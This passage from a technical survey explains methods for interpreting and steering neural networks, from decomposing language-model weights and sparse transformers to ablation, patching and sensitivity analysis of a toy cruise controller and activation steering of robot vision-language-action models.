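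Transcoders also tend to split one feature into several when they have room for more. By contrast, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count) when the team varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount. But the pieces themselves changed between runs with different random starting points. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, the best matches between runs averaged about 0.5 for the lists that pieces read and write, compared with 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. The team suspects there may be many equally good decompositions, which is a reason to be wary of treating any one piece as "the" mechanism.

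### One behaviour in several attention heads

For each token, an attention head computes a query, compares it with a key from each token so far, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. Researchers have usually studied heads one at a time. In the second layer of this model, they would have picked out one head that attends mainly to the previous token.

The decomposition found a query piece and a key piece that produce this behaviour in several heads at once. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query piece in the layer had no distinguishable effect on this attention. The heads seemed to carry mostly different information forward from those tokens, though the evidence was weak.

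Another query piece shows why a piece's activation and its importance have to be measured separately. It is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. The output depends on it in phrases such as "there is" and "it seems", but not in "the challenge is enormous", where it is also strongly active on "is". This is probably because a query can only direct attention if an earlier token has a matching key, and the matching key pieces respond to "it", "there" and "here".

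### Circuits for a pronoun and a bracket

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find the pieces responsible, the team kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the smallest set of pieces that would still produce this prediction. They ran the search once with an adversary and once with everything outside the set removed.

| Set of pieces | Number | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability with adversarial ablation of the rest |
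|---|---|---|---|
| Found with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Found without one | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two pathways. In one, MLP pieces detect that "princess" is female, and the last attention layer carries this information to the position of "lost". The other responds to the verb and promotes a pronoun. The six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, but they leave out the pieces that suppress other predictions, so this simple explanation fails when the adversary restores some of the other pieces. The 150 pieces give a fuller account, though even they don't fully withstand the adversary, and the team didn't try to explain them all.

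For "The prince lost", the equivalent search found 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the circuit for the princess. The small circuit for the prince also had six pieces. When the team ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it predicts a male pronoun by default.

The bracket circuit has 158 pieces and completes "< u , v" with ">", which the model predicts with a probability of 0.547. Information about the opening bracket travels through several attention layers, and the information arriving through the second layer helps trigger a more specific search in the third. Ablating one MLP piece lowers the probability to 0.158, ablating another lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other closing symbols, so these pieces seem to determine which kind of bracket the model closes.

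These circuits show which pieces influence which others on one prompt. They aren't an algorithm that someone could run without the model, and the team acknowledges that the gradients used to draw the connections can give inaccurate estimates of influence.

### Editing one piece by hand

The team also changed the model's behaviour by editing a single piece. Several pieces were active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and much less active on colons elsewhere. The team replaced the list that one of these pieces writes with a list that strongly promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

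For comparison, the team trained small add-ons to the same weight matrix to do the same job. An add-on trained on ten examples disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit. The hand edit is therefore most promising where there are few labelled examples, or where the engineer wants to know what the edit does. The team deliberately chose a task with unusually specialised pieces, so other edits may be harder.

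### Training a network with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to read from the start, rather than decomposing a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

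They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well with everything outside it held at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One unit in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

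Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The whole model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This result is better evidence than the circuit's score, because the score comes from removing everything else at once, the same kind of test that the six pronoun pieces passed.

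A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models to ever match the most capable ones, and they have not yet kept the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some units in the more complex circuits still do several jobs. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues linked a sparse model to an ordinary one and used changes in the sparse model to steer the ordinary one, which might eventually help to explain existing networks.

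### Units, components or sparse weights for a controller

Units are still the easiest place to start. Arora and colleagues accounted for subject-verb agreement in a much larger model with only about 200 units, without training anything new. In the toy controller, decomposition yields one piece per unit, so it adds nothing.

Decomposition becomes useful when a unit has two triggers, as h5 has with short gaps and steep descents. It would separate the gap weight from the slope weight, because different states need them. Halving only the slope weight reduces h5 from 2 to 0.5 on a 6% descent, which softens the braking on hills, and leaves the command in state B at −1.2. An engineer can see this without a special method when there are only two inputs, but it would be much harder if the gap and the slope were patterns across hundreds of camera signals.

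The three decomposition papers and the work on sparse models tested toy networks and language models, not controllers. Size would be less of an obstacle for many controllers. The cruise controller in *NNV* has only 100 hidden units, so even a thousandfold increase in computing might be practical. Decomposition leaves the original weights unchanged, whereas a sparse controller would be a new one that engineers would have to test from the beginning, and its circuits wouldn't necessarily explain the controller already in the car.

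Both methods depend on the states in the training data. If a log contained no short gaps, x2 would always be zero and no recorded command would depend on x2's weight. A decomposition could then score the gap piece as unnecessary everywhere, and sparse training could remove the weight.

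## Explaining a control decision step by step

Suppose an engineer has a recording of the car braking in state B and has to say why. The measurements in the earlier sections can be combined into one procedure:

1. Choose the decision and a similar situation in which the controller decided differently.
2. Choose the quantity to explain, such as the command, a later state of the machine, or a safety margin.
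3. Record the activations just before and during the event.
4. Ablate the candidate units, or patch them with their values from the other situation.
5. Compute how sensitive the chosen quantity is to each weight in that state.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 in full rollouts.

### Choosing a contrast

State A is a good contrast for state B because the speed error is the same and only the gap differs. The command is 0.8 in state A and −1.2 in state B, so the engineer has to explain a difference of −2.0. State C would be a poor contrast because its speed error and gap both differ from state B's, and the car brakes in both states.

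When the contrast comes from two recorded runs, it should use activations from the moment of the decision, not later ones. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) show the problem with using later activations in *Policy Gradient Steering*. They trained a network to cross a small grid by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer the upper one. A common method takes the average activations on the upper route, subtracts the average on the lower route, and adds the difference to the network's activations as it runs. This had almost no effect. The network took the upper route with probability 0.41, compared with 0.43 without steering.

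The network picks its moves at random according to a list of probabilities, so at the square where the routes split, its input and activations are the same whichever way it then goes. The activations differ only afterwards, when the agent is on a different square. Poupart and colleagues raised the probability to 0.82 with a method that uses gradients. It calculates which change in the activations would have made each chosen move more likely, and gives more weight to moves that led to the preferred route.

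### The braking in state B

The quantity to explain is the command. Only h3 has a different activation in the two states, and the earlier patching test confirmed that the gap's whole effect on the command passes through it. Zeroing h1 made the car brake harder, so h1 was moving the command towards the throttle.

Ablation and patching can disagree, so it is useful to do both. Suppose a different controller has a base command of 0.5 and two units that each subtract 1 in state B and add 2 in state A. Zeroing either unit in state B leaves a command of −0.5, so the car still brakes and neither unit looks necessary. Patching either unit with its state A value gives 0.5 − 1 + 2 = 1.5, so each looks decisive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some networks every single patch reverses the output but no single ablation does.

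The command's sensitivity of −6 to the weight from x2 to h3 shows how to soften the braking, so the engineer can now write the explanation:

> The car was 2 metres per second below its target speed, and the gap to the car in front was six metres too short. The unit h3 switches on when the gap is more than two metres too short. It subtracted 2.0 from the command, while the speed unit h1 added 0.8, so the car braked with a command of −1.2. If the gap had been long enough, h3 would have stayed off and the car would have accelerated with a command of 0.8. Lowering the weight from the gap input to h3 by 0.01 would soften the braking in this state by 0.06.

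### Following the braking through a rollout

That explanation covers one command. To see what happens next, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the target speed is 32, and the car in front holds its speed. The command is an acceleration in metres per second squared, and the required gap stays at 52 metres.

The car brakes and drops back, which lengthens the gap and lowers h3's activation. The car settles where the two units cancel, with h1 adding 0.8 and h3 subtracting 0.8. Solving 0.5·x2 − 1 = 0.8 gives x2 = 3.6, so the car follows steadily with a gap still 3.6 metres too short, which the explanation of the first command does not show.

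An ablation's effect over a rollout can also differ from its effect on a single command. Zeroing h3 for a tenth of a second adds only 0.2 metres per second to the car's speed, and later commands correct it. Zeroing h3 throughout makes the car hit the one in front after about 25 seconds. If the engineer zeroes h1 throughout, the car brakes, never speeds up again, and falls steadily further behind. In state B, h1 works against the braking, but over the whole rollout the car needs it to keep up. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, also note that an edit to a drone controller's activations affects its later observations as well as its current action.

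The sensitivities depend on which quantity the engineer chose.

| Weight or bias | Sensitivity of the command in state B | Sensitivity of the final shortfall (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 to command (0.4) | 2 | 4 |
| h3 to command (−1.0) | 2 | 1.6 |
| x2 to h3 (0.5) | −6 | −7.2 |
| h3's bias (−1) | −1 | −2 |

Lowering the outgoing weight of either h1 or h3 by 0.1 makes the car brake harder by 0.2 in state B. But lowering h1's weight reduces the final shortfall by 0.4 metres, while lowering h3's reduces it by only about 0.15. An engineer who cares about the following distance should therefore look at h1 first, but couldn't tell this from analysing the single command.

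The gap is smallest at the start of the rollout, at 46 metres, before the controller has had any effect. This minimum therefore has zero sensitivity to every weight, so it would be useless here as the safety margin to explain.

### Sensitivity over time

In the car example, the effect of a small change in a weight levels off. In other closed loops it dies away or keeps growing, and a system with one state and one weight is enough to show both:

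x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u, with u = −k·x(t)

Here x could be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. Without control, the distance grows by 10% at every step. The controller has one weight, k, and steers back by k times the distance, so x(t+1) = (1.1 − k)·x(t).

The command's sensitivity to k is −x, whatever the value of k. For the later states, write s(t) for the sensitivity of x(t) to k and differentiate the update rule:

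s(t+1) = (1.1 − k)·s(t) − x(t)

The first term carries forward the effect of all the earlier changes to the commands, and the second adds the effect of changing the current one. Starting from s(0) = 0, this works out as

s(t) = −t · (1.1 − k)^(t−1) · x(0)

The table compares two values of k, starting from x(0) = 1.

| k | Distance multiplied each step by | Sensitivity of the first command | Sensitivity of x(5) | Sensitivity of x(50) |
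|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | −1 | −2.0 | −0.0009 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | −1 | −6.1 | −546 |

The two controllers look identical if we examine only the first command, but after 50 steps the one with k = 0.05 is about 600,000 times as sensitive as the one with k = 0.3. With k = 0.3 the loop shrinks every deviation, including those caused by a change in k. With k = 0.05 the steering is too weak to stop the drift, so the loop amplifies the effect of each early change.

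Even the large figure is accurate only for tiny changes in k. Raising k from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers x(50) from 11.5 to 1, whereas the derivative predicts −15.8.

Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models*, give the general version of this rule, in which the multiplier becomes a matrix that can change at every step. It requires derivatives of the machine as well as the network, and the machine's derivatives usually come from an imperfect model. Westenbroek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the gradient of the total reward. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the rollout if the loop shrinks disturbances, and exponentially if the loop amplifies them.

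Randomness adds to the difficulty. In *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues computed gradients through rollouts of a simulated walking robot called Ant. The variance of the gradients between random runs grew exponentially with rollout length, although the robot's average performance changed smoothly with the weights. In such cases, changing the weights slightly and rerunning the simulation can give a better estimate of their effect than differentiating through the simulation.

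Runs being compared should use the same random draws, so that they differ only in the change under study. Goyal (2026) did this with simulated robot arms in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, adding a small error to one action and measuring how fast the disturbed run moved away from the undisturbed one. States in which the controller clearly shrank the error were rare, with 3 to 88 per task.

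The share of states that counted as unstable depended heavily on the number of steps measured. When the robot replayed recorded actions in a lifting task, the share was 70% over eight steps but 21% over 24, because the runs separated quickly and then stayed about the same distance apart. A sensitivity measured over time therefore means little unless the engineer states the number of steps.

### Ranking units by controllability and observability

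Control engineers have long asked two questions about the internal states of a machine. Controllability is how easily the inputs can move a state, and observability is how strongly the state shows in the output. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, treats a network's hidden activations as its states and scores each unit on both:

controllability = sum over the inputs of (∂h/∂x)²

observability = sum over the outputs of (∂y/∂h)²

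In state B, h1 has a controllability of 1 and an observability of 0.4² = 0.16, while h3 has a controllability of 0.5² = 0.25 and an observability of 1. The inputs move h1 more easily, but h3 influences the command more. h2 has a controllability of zero because it is off.

To combine the scores, Moon puts the derivatives of the units with respect to the inputs in a matrix B, and the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the units in a matrix C. The eigenvectors of BBᵀ·CᵀC are combinations of units, which Moon calls modes. The square root of a mode's eigenvalue, its Hankel singular value, measures how strongly the mode links input to output. To get a unit's importance, Moon multiplies its squared share of each mode by that mode's Hankel singular value and adds up the results.

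State B has one mode, with a strength of 0.64. The importance is 0.46 for h1 and 0.18 for h3, so the method ranks h1 first although h3 makes the car brake. This is partly because the score describes small changes around state B, while states A and B differ by six metres. The ranking also depends on scaling. The rescaled version of the controller gives the same commands and its mode has the same strength, but h3's share of the mode is 98% instead of 28%.

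Moon tried the method on two toy networks with four and six hidden units. The larger network's strongest mode fell from 0.198 to 0.060 at an input where many of its units were nearly switched off, as one would expect. But table C contains only the direct effects of the last hidden layer, so every first-layer unit has an observability of zero, even though it affects the output through the second layer. A first-layer unit still ranked highest in the smaller network because that network has a single input, and with a single input the importance score ranks units by controllability alone.

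Moon did not ablate any units, so there is no evidence yet that a high score predicts a large effect. The analysis also covers only one pass through the network and leaves out the closed loop. For now, it can help choose candidates for patching.

### Perturbing the actions instead of the network

In a long rollout, it may not be obvious which decision to explain. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) looks for the behaviour that matters most without examining the network's internals. The method adds small random shifts to a controller's actions and records the states, the actions and the total reward.

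They then fit a much simpler causal model, in which a single number Z determines the reward. One learned function computes Z from the states and actions of a run, and another converts the shifts into a change in Z. Training adjusts both functions until changing Z in the simple model affects the reward as the shifts did in the simulator. Z is a sum of contributions from each variable at each moment, so an engineer can plot them and see which movements raise the reward and when.

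In one test, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. Kekić and colleagues shifted the actions in the first 75 of 200 steps and explained the reward over the rest. For one controller, the model associated high rewards with clockwise swings from the lower right and low rewards with anticlockwise swings from the lower left. Because the task is symmetrical, this difference was a flaw in the controller. Kekić and colleagues confirmed it by comparing average rewards from the two starting sides. Another controller, according to the model, would do better with more negative torque towards the end of the shifted period. Recordings showed that this controller often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then had to swing it all the way round again.

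They also studied a simulated robot arm that returns table tennis balls. Rewards were high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and then forward to meet it, and low when it swung forward too early. The model also identified balls towards the outer edge of the table, and balls that bounced close to the net, as harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this, since more passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on its outer side than on its inner side.

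These checks make the findings credible, though comparing rewards would have been enough to find the pendulum's weaker side. The method also needs a lot of simulation. For table tennis, Kekić and colleagues ran 100,000 sets of shifts 100 times each, which took about 3,400 processor-core hours. The size of the shifts also matters, and they chose the largest shifts that did not spoil the controller's performance.

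The result describes behaviour but doesn't identify the units that produce it. For the car, the method could show that braking less in state B leads to a shorter gap, but it couldn't pick out h3. For the robot arm, it indicates that the time to record activations is around the start of the forward swing.

### Checks before accepting an explanation

A method can produce a convincing explanation regardless of which network it is applied to. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the saliency maps. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Integrated gradients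 maps still showed the outline of a bird, but their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals, so judging them by eye would have been misleading.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of this test depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed so that the relevant object was known. Passing or failing on one set of inputs is therefore limited evidence.

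The test applies to causal methods as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a brain scanner and careless statistics seemed to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. The paper collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even circuit searches found plausible explanations in random networks. The same could happen with the car. The gap can affect the command only through the hidden units, so in any controller of this design that reacts to the gap, random or trained, patching will find at least one unit that carries the difference between states A and B. However, a random controller would be unlikely to have a unit like h3, which ignores speed and switches on at a sensible distance.

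The comparison requires more than one random network. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which examines a weather-forecasting network, uses five. It also compares their explanations with one another to measure how similar two explanations are when neither network has learned anything.

The chosen units should also be compared with random ones, preferably units that are about as active. Poupart and colleagues made a similar check by adding a random direction to the grid network's activations. The probability of the upper route was 0.45, close to the 0.43 they measured without a change, so disturbing the network doesn't alone explain their 0.82.

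An explanation should then hold in rollouts that weren't used to find it. The engineer should set aside whole rollouts instead of single moments, because two moments a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same. Agreement with recorded driving is not enough either. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that in some systems, a smooth, deterministic controller that learns only from an expert's recorded actions must make exponentially larger errors in use than on the recordings, even though the machine itself is stable. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states avoid the problem.

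Retraining the controller from several random starting points shows whether the same mechanism develops again. If it doesn't, the explanation may still be right for the controller in the car, but we can't assume it applies to the next version. Retraining can't replace ablation, though. In *Insect-inspired Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control* (2026), researchers removed parts of a controller's design and trained each reduced version ten times. As with retraining after pruning, the results don't show how much the finished controller relied on the removed parts.

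Finally, the explanation should lead to a prediction that could turn out wrong. A reader of the explanation of state B might predict that the car always brakes when the gap is six metres too short. The engineer can test this by changing only the target speed, from 32 to 36 metres per second. Then h1 adds 2.4 to the command and h3 still subtracts 2.0, so the command is 0.4 and the car accelerates even though the gap is still six metres too short.

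## What studies of agents, robots and vehicles have found

The controllers in published studies range from a few hundred units that balance a pole to models with seven billion parameters that move a robot arm. With the small ones, it is practical to remove many different groups of units and rerun the task each time.

### Removing parts of a pole-balancing agent

The idea of damaging a network to learn how it works comes from neuroscience (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018, *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*). Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, applied this idea to agents for three simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and moving the cart to swing a pole up and then balancing the pole.

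Each agent had two hidden layers, with 400 and 300 ReLU units. The researchers set a block of neighbouring units to zero for a whole run and compared the total reward with the intact agent's. Then they moved the block by ten units and repeated the test. Block sizes ranged from 5% to 90% of a layer.

Removing 30% of the first layer usually harmed the two agents that had to swing something up. It didn't affect the balancing agent, which could generally lose half of that layer without harm. In the second layer, removing even small blocks of units badly harmed the two agents with a cart, while removing a third of the units barely affected the pendulum agent. Some ablations raised the reward.

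Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. The evidence for this is weak because each task had its own agent, and two agents trained on the same task from different random starting points might differ just as much.

They also measured the correlation between each first-layer unit's activation and the command to the cart. In the intact swing-up agent, most of these correlations were weak. Removing units 100 to 119, 5% of the layer, made the agent fail, and the correlations of the remaining units rose. The researchers took this as a sign that strong correlations make a controller fragile. But removing units 270 to 289 also made the agent fail, and in that case the correlations were unusually low. A failing agent also visits different states, so the correlations may have changed because the pole fell. Feeding the intact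 and pruned networks the same recorded states would test this.

The most useful result for an engineer may be a map of the activations over time. The researchers reduced the layer's activations at each moment to one point, placing similar patterns close together. The intact agent's points followed one path while it swung the pole up, jumped to another when the cart reversed to steady the pole, then alternated between two paths as the cart moved left and right. After one harmful ablation, the points were slightly off the normal paths from the beginning of the run and left them completely while the agent was steadying the pole. A map like this can show when a run goes wrong, though it doesn't identify the units responsible.

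### Goals and plans in mazes and Sokoban

Forcing units to other values is a better test than ablation of whether they represent a goal or a plan.

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Turner, Grietzer and colleagues examined the activations of a network that moves a mouse through a maze to some cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so when the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels, each a map of activations across the maze, that tracked the cheese's position. By changing these activations, they could send the mouse to a different place without moving the cheese. Their control was only partial, because the network represented the goal redundantly and also tended to head for the corner.

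Other researchers have looked for plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations that estimate a chosen quantity. For each square, one probe estimated which way the agent would later push a box off it. Together, the estimates formed routes that the agent had not yet taken. Adding the probes' weight vectors to the activations could make the agent follow a different route, so the network was using this information to choose its moves.

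In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the weights of a similar network. They found weights that extend a planned route square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target.

### Forcing "slow" and "fast" units in a robot

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "place penguin in basket", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further to imitate recorded robot movements.

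Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined what happens to the model's knowledge of words during that training. They studied OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, and models from the π0 family, which have three billion. The versions they used represent movements as special tokens in the same vocabulary as ordinary words, so they could translate each unit's outgoing weights into a list of the tokens it promotes.

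Researchers sampled ten units from each layer of π0 and of the model it was trained from. They counted a unit as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. Units with patterns were about as common after robot training as before. Training had repurposed fewer than 25% of the units for predicting actions. One of the units that had not been repurposed still promoted "tough", "strength" and "strongest", although the model now outputs only movements.

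To find out whether these units affect the robot, Häon and colleagues forced groups of them to a fixed activation. They first tested OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with ten runs per task for each setting. Forcing groups of 10 or 20 "fast" units produced on average 27.73% more movement of the robot's hand than forcing groups of "slow" units. The largest difference was 148.54%, but in at least one comparison the effect was slightly negative. These figures compare two interventions, so they don't show how much faster the robot moved than it would have if no units had been forced.

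The effect also depended on the units' depth in the model. Forcing "up" units from the first half moved the hand by an average of 0.007, compared with 0.086 for units from the second half and 0.098 for units from the whole model.

For the physical tests, the researchers trained π0-FAST to control a UR5 robot arm. In 75 demonstrations, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high level. In another 120, it carried a toy seal to a plate at one of three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the model had no labels for either.

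The researchers then chose six units for each of the words "low", "high", "slow" and "fast", and compared ten runs steered with each group to ten unsteered runs. They also tried adding the words to the instruction and forcing six random units. The "low" units gave the lowest paths and the "slow" units the slowest movements. Adding the words had a weaker effect, and the random units had almost none. The "high" and "fast" units also made little difference, perhaps because the arm moved high and fast by default.

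The labels may also have been less precise than they look. Two of the six "low" units strongly promoted "high" too, and some of the "slow" units mainly promoted "safe".

A more serious limitation of the speed test is that, at each step, the computer calculated the steered commands but the arm carried out the unsteered ones. The result therefore describes single commands in states the unsteered robot reached, not how a steered robot would move over a whole run. The study also reports no success rates. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a group of units can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and a speed measurement can't distinguish the two.

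### Adjusting the push by feedback

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) presents CTRL-STEER, a method for steering a robot by adjusting the activations of ten OpenVLA units at every step. These units promote words for directions of movement. A fixed activation is too crude because the arm may need to rise while carrying a mug but not while putting it into a microwave.

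One version calculates the forced activation α with a formula that engineers have long used for thermostats and motors:

α = 4·e + 0.5·(sum of errors so far) + 1·(change in e)

Here e is the target height or speed minus the current one. If the hand is 0.2 metres too low, the errors so far add up to 0.6, and the error hasn't changed since the last step, then α is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The method keeps α between 0 and 20. The other version replaces the formula with a small learned controller, which is rewarded both for the height or speed and for completing the task.

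The table gives averages over the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Steering | Success when steering height | Mean height (m) | Success when steering speed | Mean speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 | 71.4% | 14.2 |
| Fixed activation of 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 | 57.9% | 14.1 |
| Fixed activation of 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 | 1.9% | 12.3 |
| Formula | 71.0% | 0.79 | 72.5% | 14.3 |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

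The strong fixed activation caused most runs to fail and lowered the average height and speed it was meant to raise. It did make the fastest movements somewhat faster, raising their average excess over 20 centimetres per second from 3.0 to 4.2. The feedback methods preserved the robot's success on these tasks, but mainly because they left its height and speed almost unchanged.

The results are better on simulated tasks based on BridgeData V2, another collection of robot recordings. The learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed activation of 20 raised the speed further, to 25.2, but reduced the success rate to 14.9%. The learned controller's reward includes task success, and for LIBERO at least, the researchers trained a separate controller for each task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from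 learning to correct the robot's mistakes, which is unrelated to what the units represent.

### Keeping a chosen quantity within limits

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose the quantity first and then looked for a direction that tracks it. They averaged a layer's activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe on the result:

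estimate = W · x + b

Across several models and datasets, the probes explained 81% to 100% of the variance in the position of the robot's hand. They predicted the next movement less accurately, particularly on recordings from real robots.

If an estimate is outside the permitted range, the method adds the smallest change to the activations that brings it back to the limit:

change = (limit − estimate) × W ÷ ‖W‖²

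Suppose W is (3, 4), so ‖W‖² is 25, and the estimated lift is 0.15 metres when the limit is 0.10. The change is −0.05 × (3, 4) ÷ 25, or (−0.006, −0.008), which lowers the estimate by 0.05. If the estimate is already within the limits, the method changes nothing. The method guarantees that the probe's estimate is within the limits, but the robot's actual movement may still fall outside them.

The researchers used the method on π0.5, a later model in the π0 family, and compared the method with rewording the instruction and with the word-based units of Häon and colleagues. The percentages show how often the robot behaved as the researchers wanted.

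| Preferred behaviour | Runs per method | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Word-based units | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 100 | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle | 50 | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 50 | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 50 | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

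These are some of the clearest results from a physical robot, because the behaviour is easy to check and the arm carried out the steered commands. The robot still picked up the mug or the chosen object with every method, but the researchers didn't test whether it could finish the blender and oven tasks. They trained the probes on the unsteered runs, so the probe for the mug had only seven examples of a handle grasp. The word-based units worked well with the bowls but made the robot much less likely to hold the bottle properly, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

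Directly clipping a robot's commands is simpler than changing its network's activations, and can work just as well when the goal is to limit movement. In simulation, Buurmeijer and colleagues told the robot to lift objects by no more than 0.10 metres, or by at least 0.20. The robot met these limits much more often with probe-based steering than without it, and task success stayed high. Clipping also worked well, and it needs no access to the network. The case for changing activations is stronger for choices such as which object to pick up, which can't be expressed as a limit on one command.

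### Features that make an arm hover

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on robot models, which lets them look for features without choosing a quantity in advance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found a feature in π0.5 that was active when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. Adding this feature's direction made the arm hover over the object instead of picking it up. Another feature was active while the arm carried something towards its destination, and adding its direction made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. In one task, the arm then ran into the basket and pushed it away.

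Both effects match the features' descriptions, and each appeared in three tasks. But the researchers give no success rates or counts for these runs, and they report that many features with clear descriptions had weak or unpredictable effects when steered.

They also sorted the features into general ones and ones that had memorised particular demonstrations. In the layers they examined, about 97% of the features counted as memorised when π0.5 had trained on LIBERO, and 89% when it had trained on DROID, a larger and more varied collection. They derived the sorting rule from only 30 hand-labelled features, and it depends heavily on how many demonstrations a feature appears in, so it can misclassify a rarely needed general feature as memorised. This might well happen to a feature as rare as h3.

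Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, searched for features whose activations spiked, switched on or switched off around important moments in a robot's movement. They found these moments from the path of the robot's hand alone, by picking the fewest points that would reproduce the path when joined by straight lines.

Before any features were changed, the robot was run on the autoencoder's copy of its activations to check that it still worked. In OpenVLA's layer 16, the copy explained 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. In π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95% at every layer tested. OpenVLA outputs each part of a movement as one of 256 discrete values, so a small error can select the wrong one. In the failed runs, the arm typically stopped moving. The camera image then stayed the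 same, and the network kept repeating the command that had stopped the arm.

To avoid this, Jin and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the difference that changing a feature makes to the copy. Suppressing single features tied to events reduced OpenVLA's success. In π0.5, the part that handles images and language barely responded to changes in single features. The action expert, a separate part that generates the movements, failed under nearly every score-based method of choosing features. If almost any choice makes the robot fail, the failures are weak evidence of what the chosen features mean.

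A feature can consist of several directions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) groups directions into blocks of three, so that one block can represent something like a position in space. The study tested these blocks on another robot model, MolmoAct2, with two objects at opposite ends of a table. The instruction named one object, and the researchers changed a few features to make the model reach for the other. They first measured how far patching whole activations redirected the planned movement, then how much of this effect the chosen features reproduced in 52 new combinations of scene and instruction.

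| Information changed | Blocks needed | Effect reproduced | Ordinary features needed | Effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the object | 2.2 | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| Appearance in the image | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| Location to reach for | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98% |

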